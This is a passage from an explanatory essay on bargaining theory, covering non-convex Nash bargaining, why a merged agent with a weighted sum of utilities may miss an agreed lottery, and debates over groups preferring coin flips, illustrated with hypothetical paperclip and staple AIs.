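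Nash's conditions cannot all hold in this example. Symmetry requires equal utilities, but without a lottery, the only way to equalise them is for the winner to throw away everything above 0.4, which violates efficiency. Peitler also notes this conflict. Economists have extended Nash's theory to non-convex problems in several ways, each of which gives up something different. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys the results.

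In 1980, Kaneko dropped the requirement of a single solution. His solution is the set of all points with the highest product, so it includes both victories. This requires a weaker form of symmetry. As Xu and Yoshihara explain, Nash's symmetry condition combines anonymity, the requirement that names not matter, with equality, the requirement that the parties get the same. The two are equivalent in a convex problem with a single solution. Kaneko's solution is anonymous, since it includes the mirror image of every solution to a symmetric problem, but its outcomes can be very unequal. Kaneko also assumed that small changes in the problem do not make the solution jump to outcomes far from all the previous ones. Xu and Yoshihara showed in 2006 that his other conditions already imply this.

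In 1989, Herrero studied two-party problems with smooth frontiers. She kept Nash's symmetry condition but applied it only to convex problems, where it does not conflict with efficiency. Her conditions again lead to the points with the highest product.

In 1997, Zhou kept the requirement of a single answer but dropped equal treatment. His conditions allow the parties' gains to have different weights, so the solution maximises g₁ᵗ × g₂¹⁻ᵗ, where g₁ and g₂ are the gains and t is a number between 0 and 1. A higher t favours the first party. In the running example with lotteries, this rule gives paperclips a chance of 0.45 + 0.25t, so a weight of 0.6 produces the 60 to 40 draw. Without lotteries, the weighted rule may still leave ties that a further rule has to break. Qin, Tan and Wong proved in 2017 that if the rule must also divide a simple convex problem equally, then with two parties, the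 same party must win every tie. The obvious way to break ties fairly would be a coin toss, but that is itself a lottery, so it isn't available here.

Conley and Wilkie (1996) kept both a single answer and symmetry. Their method finds the Nash solution on the convex hull of the points with the highest product, as if the parties could use lotteries, then moves in a straight line from there towards the disagreement point until it reaches a feasible point. For the two victories, the line runs from (0.7, 0.7) towards (0, 0) and reaches the feasible set at (0.4, 0.4). This solution does not satisfy independence and can be quite wasteful. In one of Xu and Yoshihara's examples, the parties can have (1, 36), (36, 1), (2, 18), or less than any one of these, and the Conley–Wilkie solution is (2, 2). The second party could have 18 instead of 2 without the first getting any less.

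| Solution without lotteries | What it gives up | Outcome when the victories are worth (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | A single answer | Either victory |
| Herrero | Symmetry in non-convex problems | Either victory |
| Zhou | Equal treatment | The victory of one favoured side |
| Conley and Wilkie | Independence and full efficiency | 0.4 for each |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Independence and full efficiency | 0.4 for each |

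All of these are worse in some way than a fair coin, which gives each side 0.7. The equal outcomes depend on the winner being able to destroy part of what it has won. If the only possible outcomes are a victory for one side or no deal, the usual Kalai–Smorodinsky solution may not exist.

Xu and Yoshihara's own refinement, from 2019, uses fairness to break ties between outcomes with the same product of utilities. If the parties can have (3, 12), (6, 6) or (9, 4), the product is always 36. The refinement divides each party's utility by the most that party could get, which is 9 for the first and 12 for the second, and selects the outcome where the smaller fraction is highest. This is (6, 6), but a fair coin flip between (3, 12) and (9, 4) is worth (6, 8), which is better for the second party and no worse for the first. The refinement also cannot break the tie between the two AIs' victories,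 because it treats them symmetrically.

None of these theories helps the AIs in the original example, because they all, like Nash's, require an agreement that both parties strictly prefer to no deal.

### Allowing more than one acceptable bargain

Nakada and Nakamura question a different part of the independence condition. When a solution can contain several outcomes, the condition implies that adding new options cannot remove some of them and leave others. They think this is unreasonable when the outcomes are hard to compare. Suppose an arbitrator considers both an equal but poor outcome and a rich but unequal one acceptable. If a second equal outcome becomes available that is better for everybody than the first, the arbitrator should be able to drop the first equal outcome while still accepting the unequal one.

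They therefore replace this part of the condition with weaker requirements, and obtain what they call coarse Nash solutions. A coarse solution consists of all the outcomes that no other outcome beats. One outcome beats another if switching to it changes the logarithms of the parties' gains in a way that counts as an improvement. A change that makes every party better off must count as an improvement, a change that makes no party better off must not, and two improvements in a row must add up to an improvement.

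One such solution uses a threshold: an outcome beats another only if it is better for everyone or its Nash product is higher by more than a certain percentage. (The paper's second test is written as a difference between products, but its definition in logarithms implies a ratio, and only a ratio is unaffected by the choice of utility scales.) With a threshold of 25%, the two AIs could accept any draw that gives paperclips a chance between about 51.9% and 63.1%. This range includes the 60 to 40 draw but not an even coin flip.

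Tolerance of this kind weakens the case for a lottery when the sure outcomes are not too bad. The fair coin's product of 0.49 is 22.5% higher than the 0.40 from either victory. With a threshold of 25%, both victories and the coin flip would be acceptable, but a threshold of 20% would rule out the victories.

If a coarse solution also treats the parties anonymously, it includes every point with the highest ordinary Nash product. In the running example, an arbitrator who accepts these weaker conditions may accept odds other than Nash's 57.5%, but cannot reject 57.5%. The theory also works without convexity, though it again assumes that some agreement would benefit all the parties.

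### Do negotiators ever settle on a lottery?

Dave de Jonge, a computer scientist who works on automated negotiation, objects that real negotiators hardly ever settle on a lottery. If so, a theory that adds lotteries to make the feasible set convex describes negotiations that hardly ever happen. Bastianello and LiCalzi make a related complaint about the Nash solution. They write that economists often use it to predict the results of bargaining, but almost nobody uses it in a real negotiation, partly because it is hard to explain what the product of two people's utilities means.

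They suggest an interpretation of the product that does not require the parties to rank lotteries. A mediator proposes an agreement without knowing exactly what each side will accept. If the two sides' minimum demands are independent, the probability that both accept is the product of their separate probabilities of accepting, so the mediator should propose whatever maximises that product. Suppose the mediator thinks that the paperclip AI's probability of accepting a draw rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0.45 to 0.70, and that the staple AI's falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. The best proposal is again 57.5%. Each AI would accept it with probability one-half, so it would succeed only a quarter of the time. This interpretation explains the product, but lotteries are still needed here because only draws have any chance of success.

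People may rarely use lotteries largely because they can pay each other instead. If two heirs each value a painting at $100,000, one can take it and pay the other $50,000 rather than toss a coin for it. Nash also discussed this case. When both parties value money roughly in proportion to its amount, payments between them make the frontier a straight line, just as a lottery does between two outcomes, and the Nash solution gives both the same profit in money. Payments therefore provide the benefits of a convex feasible set without the risk of a lottery. Xu and Yoshihara cite the economist Robert Bishop, who showed in 1960 that two competing firms can face a non-convex problem and that Nash's solution does not apply to it if they cannot make side payments.

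De Jonge's observation is therefore good evidence about people who have money, or several issues to trade against each other, but weaker evidence about the two AIs, which cannot compensate each other. It still matters in practice, because a procedure that nobody uses is untested, and parties may distrust it for that reason alone.

Game theory offers another reason to doubt that a lottery would emerge by itself. *Bargaining with non-convexities* (Herings and Predtetchinski, 2015) studies a standard game in which players make proposals and the others accept or reject them. It considers equilibria in which players' strategies do not depend on the history of the negotiation. Even when the set of possible payoffs is not convex, there is such an equilibrium in which the players agree without delay. In every equilibrium with history-independent strategies, the players do not randomise on the way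 to agreement. Their individual incentives lead them to a sure agreement, even though randomising can produce better payoffs for everyone.

This result concerns players who randomise over what they do, not players who propose a lottery. If a player can propose "toss this coin, and the winner takes everything", the others can accept or reject that as a single definite proposal, and the group can reach a lottery without any player acting at random. The two AIs therefore need a way to propose a lottery explicitly, with stated odds and a source of randomness that both trust. They also need a way to make the loser respect the result.

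## Why can a merged agent with a weighted sum of utilities miss the agreed bargain?

Two AIs that have agreed on a draw might try to secure the agreement by building a merged agent, which receives the resources of both and acts on an agreed objective. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, an earlier post to the SL4 list, compared the choice between trading and merging to the one facing two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people who run the firm act in its owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

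The two AIs then have to decide what the third should want. The usual proposal is a weighted sum, a single utility function formed by adding the parties' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If u₁ is the paperclip AI's utility and u₂ the staple AI's, the merged agent maximises the expected value of

w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. There are good theoretical reasons to choose an objective of this form. But no value of w makes the merged agent prefer the 57.5% draw that the two AIs agreed on.

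### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group also does so according to its own preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

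Harsanyi was writing about ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare had all argued for utilitarianism while taking for granted that utilities should be added up. But Harsanyi's theorem applies to any group, and the proof for two AIs takes only a few lines.

Let the merged agent assign utility P to a universe in which paperclips reach 60%, S to one in which staples do, and N to one in which neither does. It needs only these three numbers, because both original AIs are indifferent between, say, a universe with 60% paperclips and one with 70%, so the merged agent must be too. If a lottery gives paperclips a chance p and staples a chance q, the merged agent values it at

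pP + qS + (1 − p − q)N = N + (P − N)p + (S − N)q.

Since p and q are the two AIs' expected utilities, this is their weighted sum, with weights P − N and S − N. The general proof uses the same two facts, that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities and that it must average over a mixture of two prospects in the same way theirs do.

The assumptions so far don't require the weights to be positive. In a forum comment, Treutlein notes that similar assumptions also allow an "anti-utilitarianism" that counts everybody's utility negatively. Such a merged agent would try to keep both paperclips and staples below 60%. To rule this out, the two AIs can require the merged agent to prefer any change that one of them wants and the other does not mind. P and S must then both be greater than N.

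The unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the scales, as Treutlein also points out. Here, the phrase always means equal weights on scales where failure is 0 and success is 1.

### Every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem is about the form of an agent's utility function, and a result from geometry connects weighted sums to the bargains. At any point on the frontier of a convex set, there is a straight line, called a supporting line, that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The line's slope determines weights for which all points on the line have the same weighted sum and all points on the inner side have a lower one. The point where the line touches the set therefore has the highest weighted sum available.

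Every point on the Pareto frontier of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights. Without lotteries, the feasible set may not be convex, and this can fail. Suppose each side values a share s at s². An even split is then worth 0.25 to each side and is efficient among sure divisions, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights sum to 1, the even split scores 0.25, while giving everything to one of the sides scores at least 0.5.

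Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that efficient points do not quite match the points that maximise weighted sums. If all the weights are positive, any point that maximises the sum is efficient. But some efficient points maximise only sums that give one party no weight, and an agent maximising such a sum can be wasteful. If w is 1, for example, the merged agent does not care whether resources that are useless to the first party go to the second party or to nobody.

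Che and colleagues solve this by maximising several weighted sums in turn. The agent maximises one sum, then uses another to choose among the outcomes that tied for first place, and so on, ending with a sum in which every weight is positive. They prove that a point is efficient exactly when some sequence of this kind leads to it, and that the sequence never needs more rounds than there are parties. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes a related problem for groups that satisfy Harsanyi's conditions only approximately. A natural approximate version of the rule against ignoring anybody's preferences is too weak to guarantee everybody a positive weight.

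Given these results, two parties could try to agree on an efficient bargain, find a weighted sum of their utilities that it maximises, and build an agent with those weights. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, g₁ and g₂. If a tiny change in the agreement adds e₁ to the first party's utility and e₂ to the second's, it adds about g₂e₁ + g₁e₂ to this product. No feasible change can make this amount positive at the solution, so the solution also maximises g₂u₁ + g₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities. Each party's weight is therefore the other party's gain. In the running example both AIs gain 0.125, so their weights are equal.

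In *Complete Class*, a post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski (2018) used supporting lines to argue that a coalition should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A commenter, jessicata, replied that the argument shows only that we can describe an efficient outcome as maximising a weighted sum after the fact, not that maximising the sum would have produced that outcome. She gave Nash bargaining as an example, and abramdemski largely agreed. Another commenter, cousin_it, added that the theory gives no help in choosing the weights.

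The agreed bargain may be only one of many outcomes that maximise the weighted sum, so the merged agent may choose a different one. A less serious problem is that the parties cannot work out the right weights until they have settled the bargain.

### No weight picks 57.5%

With lotteries, the Pareto frontier for the two AIs is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A straight stretch of the frontier like this is called a flat segment. If paperclips win with probability p, the merged agent values the lottery at

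wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p.

When w is above one half, the weighted sum rises with p, so the merged agent makes paperclips for certain. When w is below one half, the sum falls with p, so the agent makes staples for certain. When w is exactly one half, the sum is 0.5 whatever p is, so the agent is indifferent between the agreed draw at (0.575, 0.425) and any other, and has no reason to keep to the agreed one.

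The merged agent's choice changes abruptly at w = 0.5, even though its preference is slight near that point. With w = 0.501, it values certain paperclips at 0.501 and the agreed draw at 0.50015. It therefore chooses certain paperclips, which reduces the staple AI's chance of success from 42.5% to zero for a gain of less than a thousandth of a unit on the merged agent's own scale.

Setting the weights equal would not protect the deal, because any small practical difference would break the tie. Suppose the merged agent finds that it would reach the paperclip target with probability 0.99 and the staple target with probability 0.98. With equal weights, it makes paperclips. The two AIs could have prevented this by setting w at 98/197, or about 0.497, but that would only have made the merged agent indifferent again.

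The difficulty arises when a lottery is efficient. A lottery's weighted sum is the average of the sums of its possible outcomes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the lottery maximises the sum, so does each of its possible outcomes. A merged agent with fixed weights may therefore be willing to accept an efficient lottery, but it never strictly prefers it to every alternative.

### Two rational AIs that refuse to merge

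Dai used the paperclip and staple example to correct his earlier proposal that two AIs could create a third, with a utility function that was a linear combination of theirs, and hand over their assets to it. In the example, the third AI would pursue whichever goal had the higher chance of success, even if it was only slightly higher. If the two AIs knew these chances before the merger, the one with the less promising goal would refuse to merge.

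With unequal weights, one AI would refuse to merge because it would do better by fighting. A merged agent with w = 0.6 gives the staple AI a utility of 0 instead of the 0.30 it could get from war, and one with w = 0.4 gives the paperclip AI 0 instead of 0.45. With w = 0.5, neither AI can tell from the utility function what it will get. Dai wrote that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%, which is reasonable for evenly matched AIs that would lose little in a war. In the running example, the staple AI would accept any chance above 30%.

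Dai traced the problem to the fact that an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a gamble to every outcome the gamble might produce. It can prefer a gamble for the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it, as an agent that values a share s at s² does. But for both AIs to agree to the merger, the merged agent would have to prefer a draw between paperclips and staples to guaranteed paperclips and also to guaranteed staples.

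Dai concluded that two "rational" AIs, meaning ones that conform to standard decision theory, may be unwilling to merge into a rational AI but willing to merge into an "irrational" one. An agent built to maximise the Nash product of the original AIs' expected gains would be irrational in this sense. It would choose a 57.5% draw over either certain victory, which violates the independence axiom, though whether that is a fault in a group is disputed. Dai suggested that AIs might not conform to standard decision theory because it was made for individuals, while AIs may have to represent groups.

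### Drawing the weights before building the agent

The two AIs can keep the draw and still end up with a rational successor if they hold the draw before they build it. In the discussion under abramdemski's post, cousin_it proposed that the merging process choose the merged AI's utility function at random. The two AIs could agree, for example, to set w = 0.6 with probability 0.575 and w = 0.4 otherwise. They would then draw the weight, build an agent that maximises the resulting sum, and hand over their resources. The first weight leads to paperclips and the second to staples, so the original AIs get expected utilities of 0.575 and 0.425.

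The exact weights make no difference as long as one is above one half and the other is below it. They could be 1 and 0, in which case the procedure amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether to build a pure paperclip maximiser or a pure staple maximiser.

The two AIs must not replace the random draw with the average weight, though. In the example, the average is 0.575 × 0.6 + 0.425 × 0.4 = 0.515. An agent with w = 0.515 always makes paperclips, which leaves the staple AI with nothing.

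The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose the AIs build an agent with w = 0.515 and ask it to toss the coin itself. It would rather make paperclips at once, because the toss carries a 42.5% risk of the outcome it considers worse. With w = 0.5, it would be indifferent between tossing the coin and not tossing it. To rely on it, the AIs would have to give it a firm instruction, in addition to its utility function, to toss the coin and obey the result.

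Dai was right that no fixed weights satisfy both AIs, but with this repair they need not build an irrational agent. They can agree on a random procedure that always produces an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. This leaves open whether the pair counts as irrational for wanting the procedure, and whether the losing AI would go through with the handover.

### Where a flat segment runs into a curve

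In the running example, random weights are enough because the ends of the flat segment are sharp corners. Every w above one half makes the merged agent choose (1, 0). If the segment runs smoothly into a curve, there may be no weight that makes the agent choose the segment's end.

The frontier has this shape in the earlier example of a party that values its share s at s² and bargains with one that values the remainder at √(1 − s). With lotteries, it runs straight from (0, 1) to (64/81, 1/3), where the first party has eight-ninths of the prize, and then curves. The line and the curve have the same slope where they meet, so only one pair of weights supports the meeting point. These weights are in the ratio 27 to 32, and the sum

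27u₁ + 32u₂

is 32 at both ends of the segment and everywhere between them. If the first party's weight is any lower, the merged agent gives everything to the second party. If it is any higher, the agent gives the first party more than eight-ninths. At the exact ratio, it is indifferent along the whole segment.

cousin_it's proposal deals with this by giving the merged agent a second objective that counts only when the first is tied. This is called a lexicographic rule, because it works in the way that a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent that maximises 27u₁ + 32u₂, and breaks ties by maximising u₁, gives the first party exactly eight-ninths.

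The parties can now reach every point on the segment by choosing at random between two agents. To carry out the Nash solution found earlier, in which the first party has a 75% chance of eight-ninths, they should, with probability 0.75, build the agent that breaks ties in favour of u₁, and otherwise build one with the same main objective that breaks ties in favour of u₂. This gives them the agreed expected utilities of 0.59 and 0.50.

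At first jessicata doubted that the tie-breaking was necessary, since every point on a face of a polyhedron is a mixture of the face's corners. She accepted it after cousin_it explained that he meant a frontier that changes smoothly from flat to curved. He conceded that the issue might not matter with only finitely many possibilities. With two parties, the hull of a finite set of outcomes is a polygon, and each corner on its frontier is the unique best point for some range of positive weights.

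Even on a smooth frontier, two parties can get very close to the agreed bargain without a tie-breaking rule. The critical weight is 27/59, or about 0.458, and an agent with w = 0.46 gives the first party 89.2% of the prize instead of 88.9%. Che and colleagues warn that such approximations are less safe for larger groups. A point that positive weights approach in the limit is always efficient with two parties, but they describe a feasible set for three parties in which the limiting point is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available point is better for at least one party and worse for none.

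Lexicographic sums also appear in ethics. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) propose that a social planner should rank several utilitarian sums in order of priority. They interpret this order as a moral priority of needs over wants, whereas in a merger the order only selects one end of a segment along which the main objective is constant.

### A curved frontier needs no coin

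A weighted sum works much better when both sides have diminishing returns. Suppose the two AIs value their shares of the universe at √s and √(1 − s). The frontier is then a quarter of a circle, which bulges outward and has no flat segment. The merged agent maximises

w√s + (1 − w)√(1 − s).

At the best division, moving a little more of the universe to either side must leave the sum unchanged. This requires w/√s = (1 − w)/√(1 − s), and squaring both sides gives

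s = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Each weight leads to exactly one division, and every division has a weight that leads to it.

| Weight on the paperclip AI | All-or-nothing goals: chance of paperclips | Square-root utilities: paperclip AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.50 | Anything from 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% |

Bargaining first and choosing the weights afterwards now works. War is still worth 0.45 to the paperclip AI and 0.30 to the staple AI, which for these utilities could mean that the winner keeps the whole universe three-quarters of the time and otherwise nothing survives. The Nash solution gives the paperclip AI about 57.2% of the universe for certain. The gains over war are 0.306 for the paperclip AI and 0.354 for the staple AI, so the weight on the paperclip AI's utility is 0.354/(0.306 + 0.354), or about 0.536.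 An agent with that weight chooses the agreed division without further instruction. If the AIs set the weight too high by 0.01, the paperclip AI's share rises by only about two percentage points.

Random weights would make both AIs worse off here. If a fair coin chose between w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, each AI would get either 16% or 84% of the universe, for an expected utility of 0.66, compared with 0.71 from an even split. So the two AIs need to know the shape of their frontier before they decide how to merge, because they need a random draw on a flat segment but would lose expected utility by using one on a curve.

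Many real cases will lie between these extremes, because a frontier can be curved and still be nearly flat. If each side values a share s of the universe at s^0.9, a weight of 0.55 gives the first side about 88% of the universe, compared with 60% under square-root utilities. The split is even more extreme for the people in Forethought's example, who spend money first on basic goods and then on simulations they value linearly. If two of them entrust a combined $1 million to a merged agent that gives one of them a weight of 0.51, their utility formula implies that the agent would spend about $369 on the other person and the remaining $999,631 on the favoured one. A small error in the weights still determines who gets almost everything, even though neither person's values have a threshold and both have diminishing returns at first.

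Agents with more complicated goals may have more strongly curved frontiers, since they have more ways to trade something they value little for something they value a lot. If so, a fixed weighted sum would often be good enough. But complicated goals do not guarantee a strongly curved frontier.

### When uncertain costs do the work of a coin

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example that needs no threshold. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. If they merge into an expected-utility maximiser that uses a weighted sum of their utilities, it must give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent about who gets it. Bob would reject the first option and Alice would reject the second. If the merged agent is indifferent, the smallest incentive could lead it to give all the cake to either of them. They could toss a coin to choose between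 the first two options, but then the combined system would not be acting as a single expected-utility maximiser, and the loser would have a reason to back out.

Here the values are linear, so the flat segment exists without any lottery. An even split of the cake is already efficient, but the weighted sum fails to select it for the same reason it fails to select the draw between paperclips and staples.

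One reply is that indifference about who gets the cake can be useful. Alice and Bob seldom know in advance exactly how hard it will be to supply each of them, and an agent that doesn't care who benefits can always make whichever cake turns out to be easier to produce. Suppose their shared resources can make either 2 units of one person's favourite cake or 1 unit of the other's. Each cake is equally likely to be the easier one to make, and Alice and Bob merge before they find out which it is.

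With equal weights, the merged agent always makes whichever cake needs fewer resources. Each person then has an even chance of getting 2 units and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected 1.0. If they instead divide the resources equally, each person's half makes 1 unit when their cake needs fewer resources and 0.5 when it needs more, for an average of 0.75. Flipping a coin for all the resources is also worth 0.75 to each person, because the winner is equally likely to get 2 units or 1 unit and the loser gets nothing. Alice and Bob both do better in expectation with the merged agent because it gives them the same even chance as a coin flip, but always uses the resources for the cake that needs fewer of them.

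The weights no longer have to be exact either. When Alice's cake is cheap, the agent makes it if 2w is greater than 1 − w, which means w is above one-third. When Bob's is cheap, the agent makes his if 2(1 − w) is greater than w, which means w is below two-thirds. Any weight between one-third and two-thirds therefore leads to the same policy of making whichever cake is cheap. On the graph of expected utilities, the uncertainty has turned the middle of a flat segment into a corner at (1, 1).

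Dai's argument allows for this reply, because he assumed that the AIs know the chances of success before they merge. If they don't, and they both think there is a 57.5% chance that paperclips will turn out to be slightly easier, an agent with equal weights gives them the agreed odds without a coin flip. Those exact odds would be a coincidence, but if the possible levels of difficulty cover a wide enough range, the two AIs could adjust w until the odds were right.

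Ngo accepted these points for the idealised case, but argued that the arrangement fails under slightly more realistic conditions. During the bargaining, both sides have an incentive to overstate how hard it is to supply them with cake. Once Alice learns that her cake is the expensive one, she has a reason to abandon the deal. An outsider, such as a friend of Alice's, might also divert Bob's resources to her by offering the merged agent cheaper ingredients on condition that she gets the cake.

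The last objection is strongest when costs are nearly equal. With equal weights and equal costs, a 1% discount from Alice's friend is enough to leave Bob with nothing. If Bob's cake costs half as much to make as Alice's, the friend would have to cut the cost of Alice's cake by more than half. Large cost differences therefore make the merged agent harder to manipulate and the merger more valuable.

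Even when it is uncertain which cake will take fewer resources to make, a merged agent can still need a further rule if the two sides bring unequal resources. Suppose Alice contributes four-fifths of the resources and Bob one-fifth. Without merging, they can expect 1.2 and 0.3 units, so Alice would reject a merger that gave each of them 1.0. The Nash solution gives Alice 1.275 and Bob 0.45. This point lies on the flat segment between (1, 1) and (1.5, 0), so it maximizes a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is exactly two-thirds. With that weight, the agent makes Alice's cake whenever hers takes fewer resources, but has no preference between the cakes when Bob's does. To carry out the bargain, Alice and Bob must also instruct it to spend 55% of the resources on Alice's cake in that case, or to give her a 55% chance of getting everything.

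## Is it irrational for a group to prefer the coin flip?

A merged agent can obey an instruction to toss a coin, but if it maximises expected utility it cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of the possible results. Suppose outcome A is at least as good as outcome B, and a lottery gives A with probability λ and otherwise B. Then

u(lottery) = λu(A) + (1 − λ)u(B)

≤ λu(A) + (1 − λ)u(A) = u(A).

This depends on the independence axiom. If A is at least as good as B, then mixing each of them with A at even odds must keep them in that order, so a coin flip between A and A is at least as good as a coin flip between B and A. But a coin flip between A and A is just A. Any agent that prefers the flip to both of its outcomes therefore violates independence. (The reverse doesn't hold. An agent that follows Buchak's theory violates independence too, but it never values a gamble above the best thing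 the gamble can produce.)

Neither of the two AIs has the forbidden preference.

| | Certain paperclips | 57.5% draw | War | Certain staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI | 1 | 0.575 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Staple AI | 0 | 0.425 | 0.30 | 1 |

Each AI ranks the coin flip below its own victory and above the other side's. They agree to the coin flip because each would rather fight than accept the other's certain victory, so there is no certain outcome that both will accept. The pair violates independence only if we treat it as one agent and infer its preferences from what the two sides agree on. Harsanyi did treat groups as single agents, since his theorem assumes that the group has preferences and that these satisfy independence.

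### Diamond's objection

Diamond objected to this assumption in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible unit of a good, and two identical people, A and B, could receive it. The government can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to choose between them.

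If the coin lands heads, A gets the good under either policy. If it lands tails, B gets it under the coin policy and A gets it under the other, but a government that cares equally about both people thinks these results are equally good. Since the policies are equally good however the coin lands, independence requires the government to be indifferent between them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake", a phrase that the philosophy paper *Fairness and risk attitudes* takes up. If A would benefit slightly more from the good, independence requires the government to give it to A without a toss, just as a merged agent with w = 0.501 makes paperclips.

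Harsanyi replied in 1975. According to Epstein and Segal, he denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer, and added that even if they did, nobody would need to hold one, because accidents of birth and personal history are already a "great biological lottery". In one of his examples, a government could use genetic engineering to reassign people's genes at random or leave them alone, and hardly anybody would think random reassignment morally better. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called the axioms of expected utility "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

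Epstein and Segal agree with him about the genes but explain the case differently. They argue that everybody had the same chance of getting good genes before birth, so a fair draw has already taken place and a second one would add nothing. This seems right about genes, but the same reasoning would make Diamond's coin pointless, because A and B also had equal chances before birth of being the person whom the government happens to favour. Anyone defending the coin has to say from what moment chances count, and their theory does not specify this.

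The two AIs face a version of this question. Luck may have decided which of them became stronger, and the Nash solution reflects that luck because it takes the war payoffs as given. But luck has not yet decided who gets the universe, so the biological lottery is no reason for them to skip the draw.

### Broome on fairness

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice and argued that utilitarianism cannot answer this properly. On his theory, some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, or duties owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have claims to one indivisible good, nobody can do this directly. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, explains Broome's surrogate, a weighted lottery that gives each person a chance of getting the good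 proportional to the strength of their claim.

Fairness in Broome's sense can be worthless to the people who receive it. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount of the good, even if that amount is nothing. If the two AIs have equal claims to the universe, an even split is perfectly fair but leaves both with a utility of 0. A lottery is only a surrogate for fairness, but it gives each AI a real chance of success. Its odds would be even, because Broome's weights reflect claims and military strength is not a claim. Both AIs would still accept it, because 50% lies between 45% and 70%.

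In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. So his theory gives a reason to toss a coin when the stakes on both sides are similar, but it doesn't imply that groups should always prefer lotteries.

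### A theory in which the coin is better

Epstein and Segal replaced independence with two other conditions, both of which apply to policies that are equally good for society. The first condition, which is weaker than independence, makes mixing two such policies at odds of two to one as good as mixing them at one to two, and similarly for any other odds. The second condition contradicts independence. It makes an even coin flip between the policies strictly better than either one when some people prefer one policy and some prefer the other. Together with standard assumptions, these conditions imply that society maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one that contains squares and products as well as sums.

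The product of two parties' gains, called the Nash product, is a function of this kind, at least where both gain. In the running example, a draw that gives paperclips a 50% chance and one that gives them 65% both have a Nash product of 0.010. Tossing a coin between these two draws gives paperclips a 57.5% chance overall and raises the product to 0.0156. A group can therefore prefer the coin toss without giving up all consistency, because a group that follows the Nash product still obeys a precise set of conditions.

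### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, has proposed a related rule that he would apply to individuals as well as groups. An agent is geometrically rational if it has one or more utility functions with values in a bounded interval, attaches a probability to each, and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, using those probabilities as weights. With two utility functions and a weight w on the first, it maximises

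(expected u₁)ʷ × (expected u₂)¹⁻ʷ.

A geometrically rational agent calculates the expected value of each utility function, then combines the results by multiplying. If all the weight is on one function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so geometric rationality is the less demanding standard.

For paperclips and staples, the rule gives pʷ(1 − p)¹⁻ʷ, which is highest at p = w. An agent with a weight of 0.575 therefore prefers exactly the agreed draw, valuing it at about 0.51 and either certain victory at 0. No weighted sum can make an agent prefer a draw to both certain victories. However, the result depends on the zero points of the utility scales: equal weights lead to a 50% draw if failure is set at zero, but to the Nash solution of 57.5% if war is set at zero.

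Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would move there if these were the only options. Then Bob learns of a job in California that they think he has an 80% chance of getting. He likes California much better than Boston, and Alice likes the two about equally. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob will probably get an outcome he likes very much, so they let Alice have her preference if he doesn't get the job.

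Garrabrant gave no utilities, so the ones here are added to his example. With equal weights the couple can simply compare products.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.279 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

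The couple chooses Boston over Atlanta, but when each is combined with the same 80% chance of California, they choose the plan with Atlanta. This violates the independence axiom. A couple that maximised the sum of their utilities would choose Boston in both cases, because choosing Atlanta instead lowers Bob's utility by 0.4 and raises Alice's by only 0.2.

### Can somebody exploit the couple?

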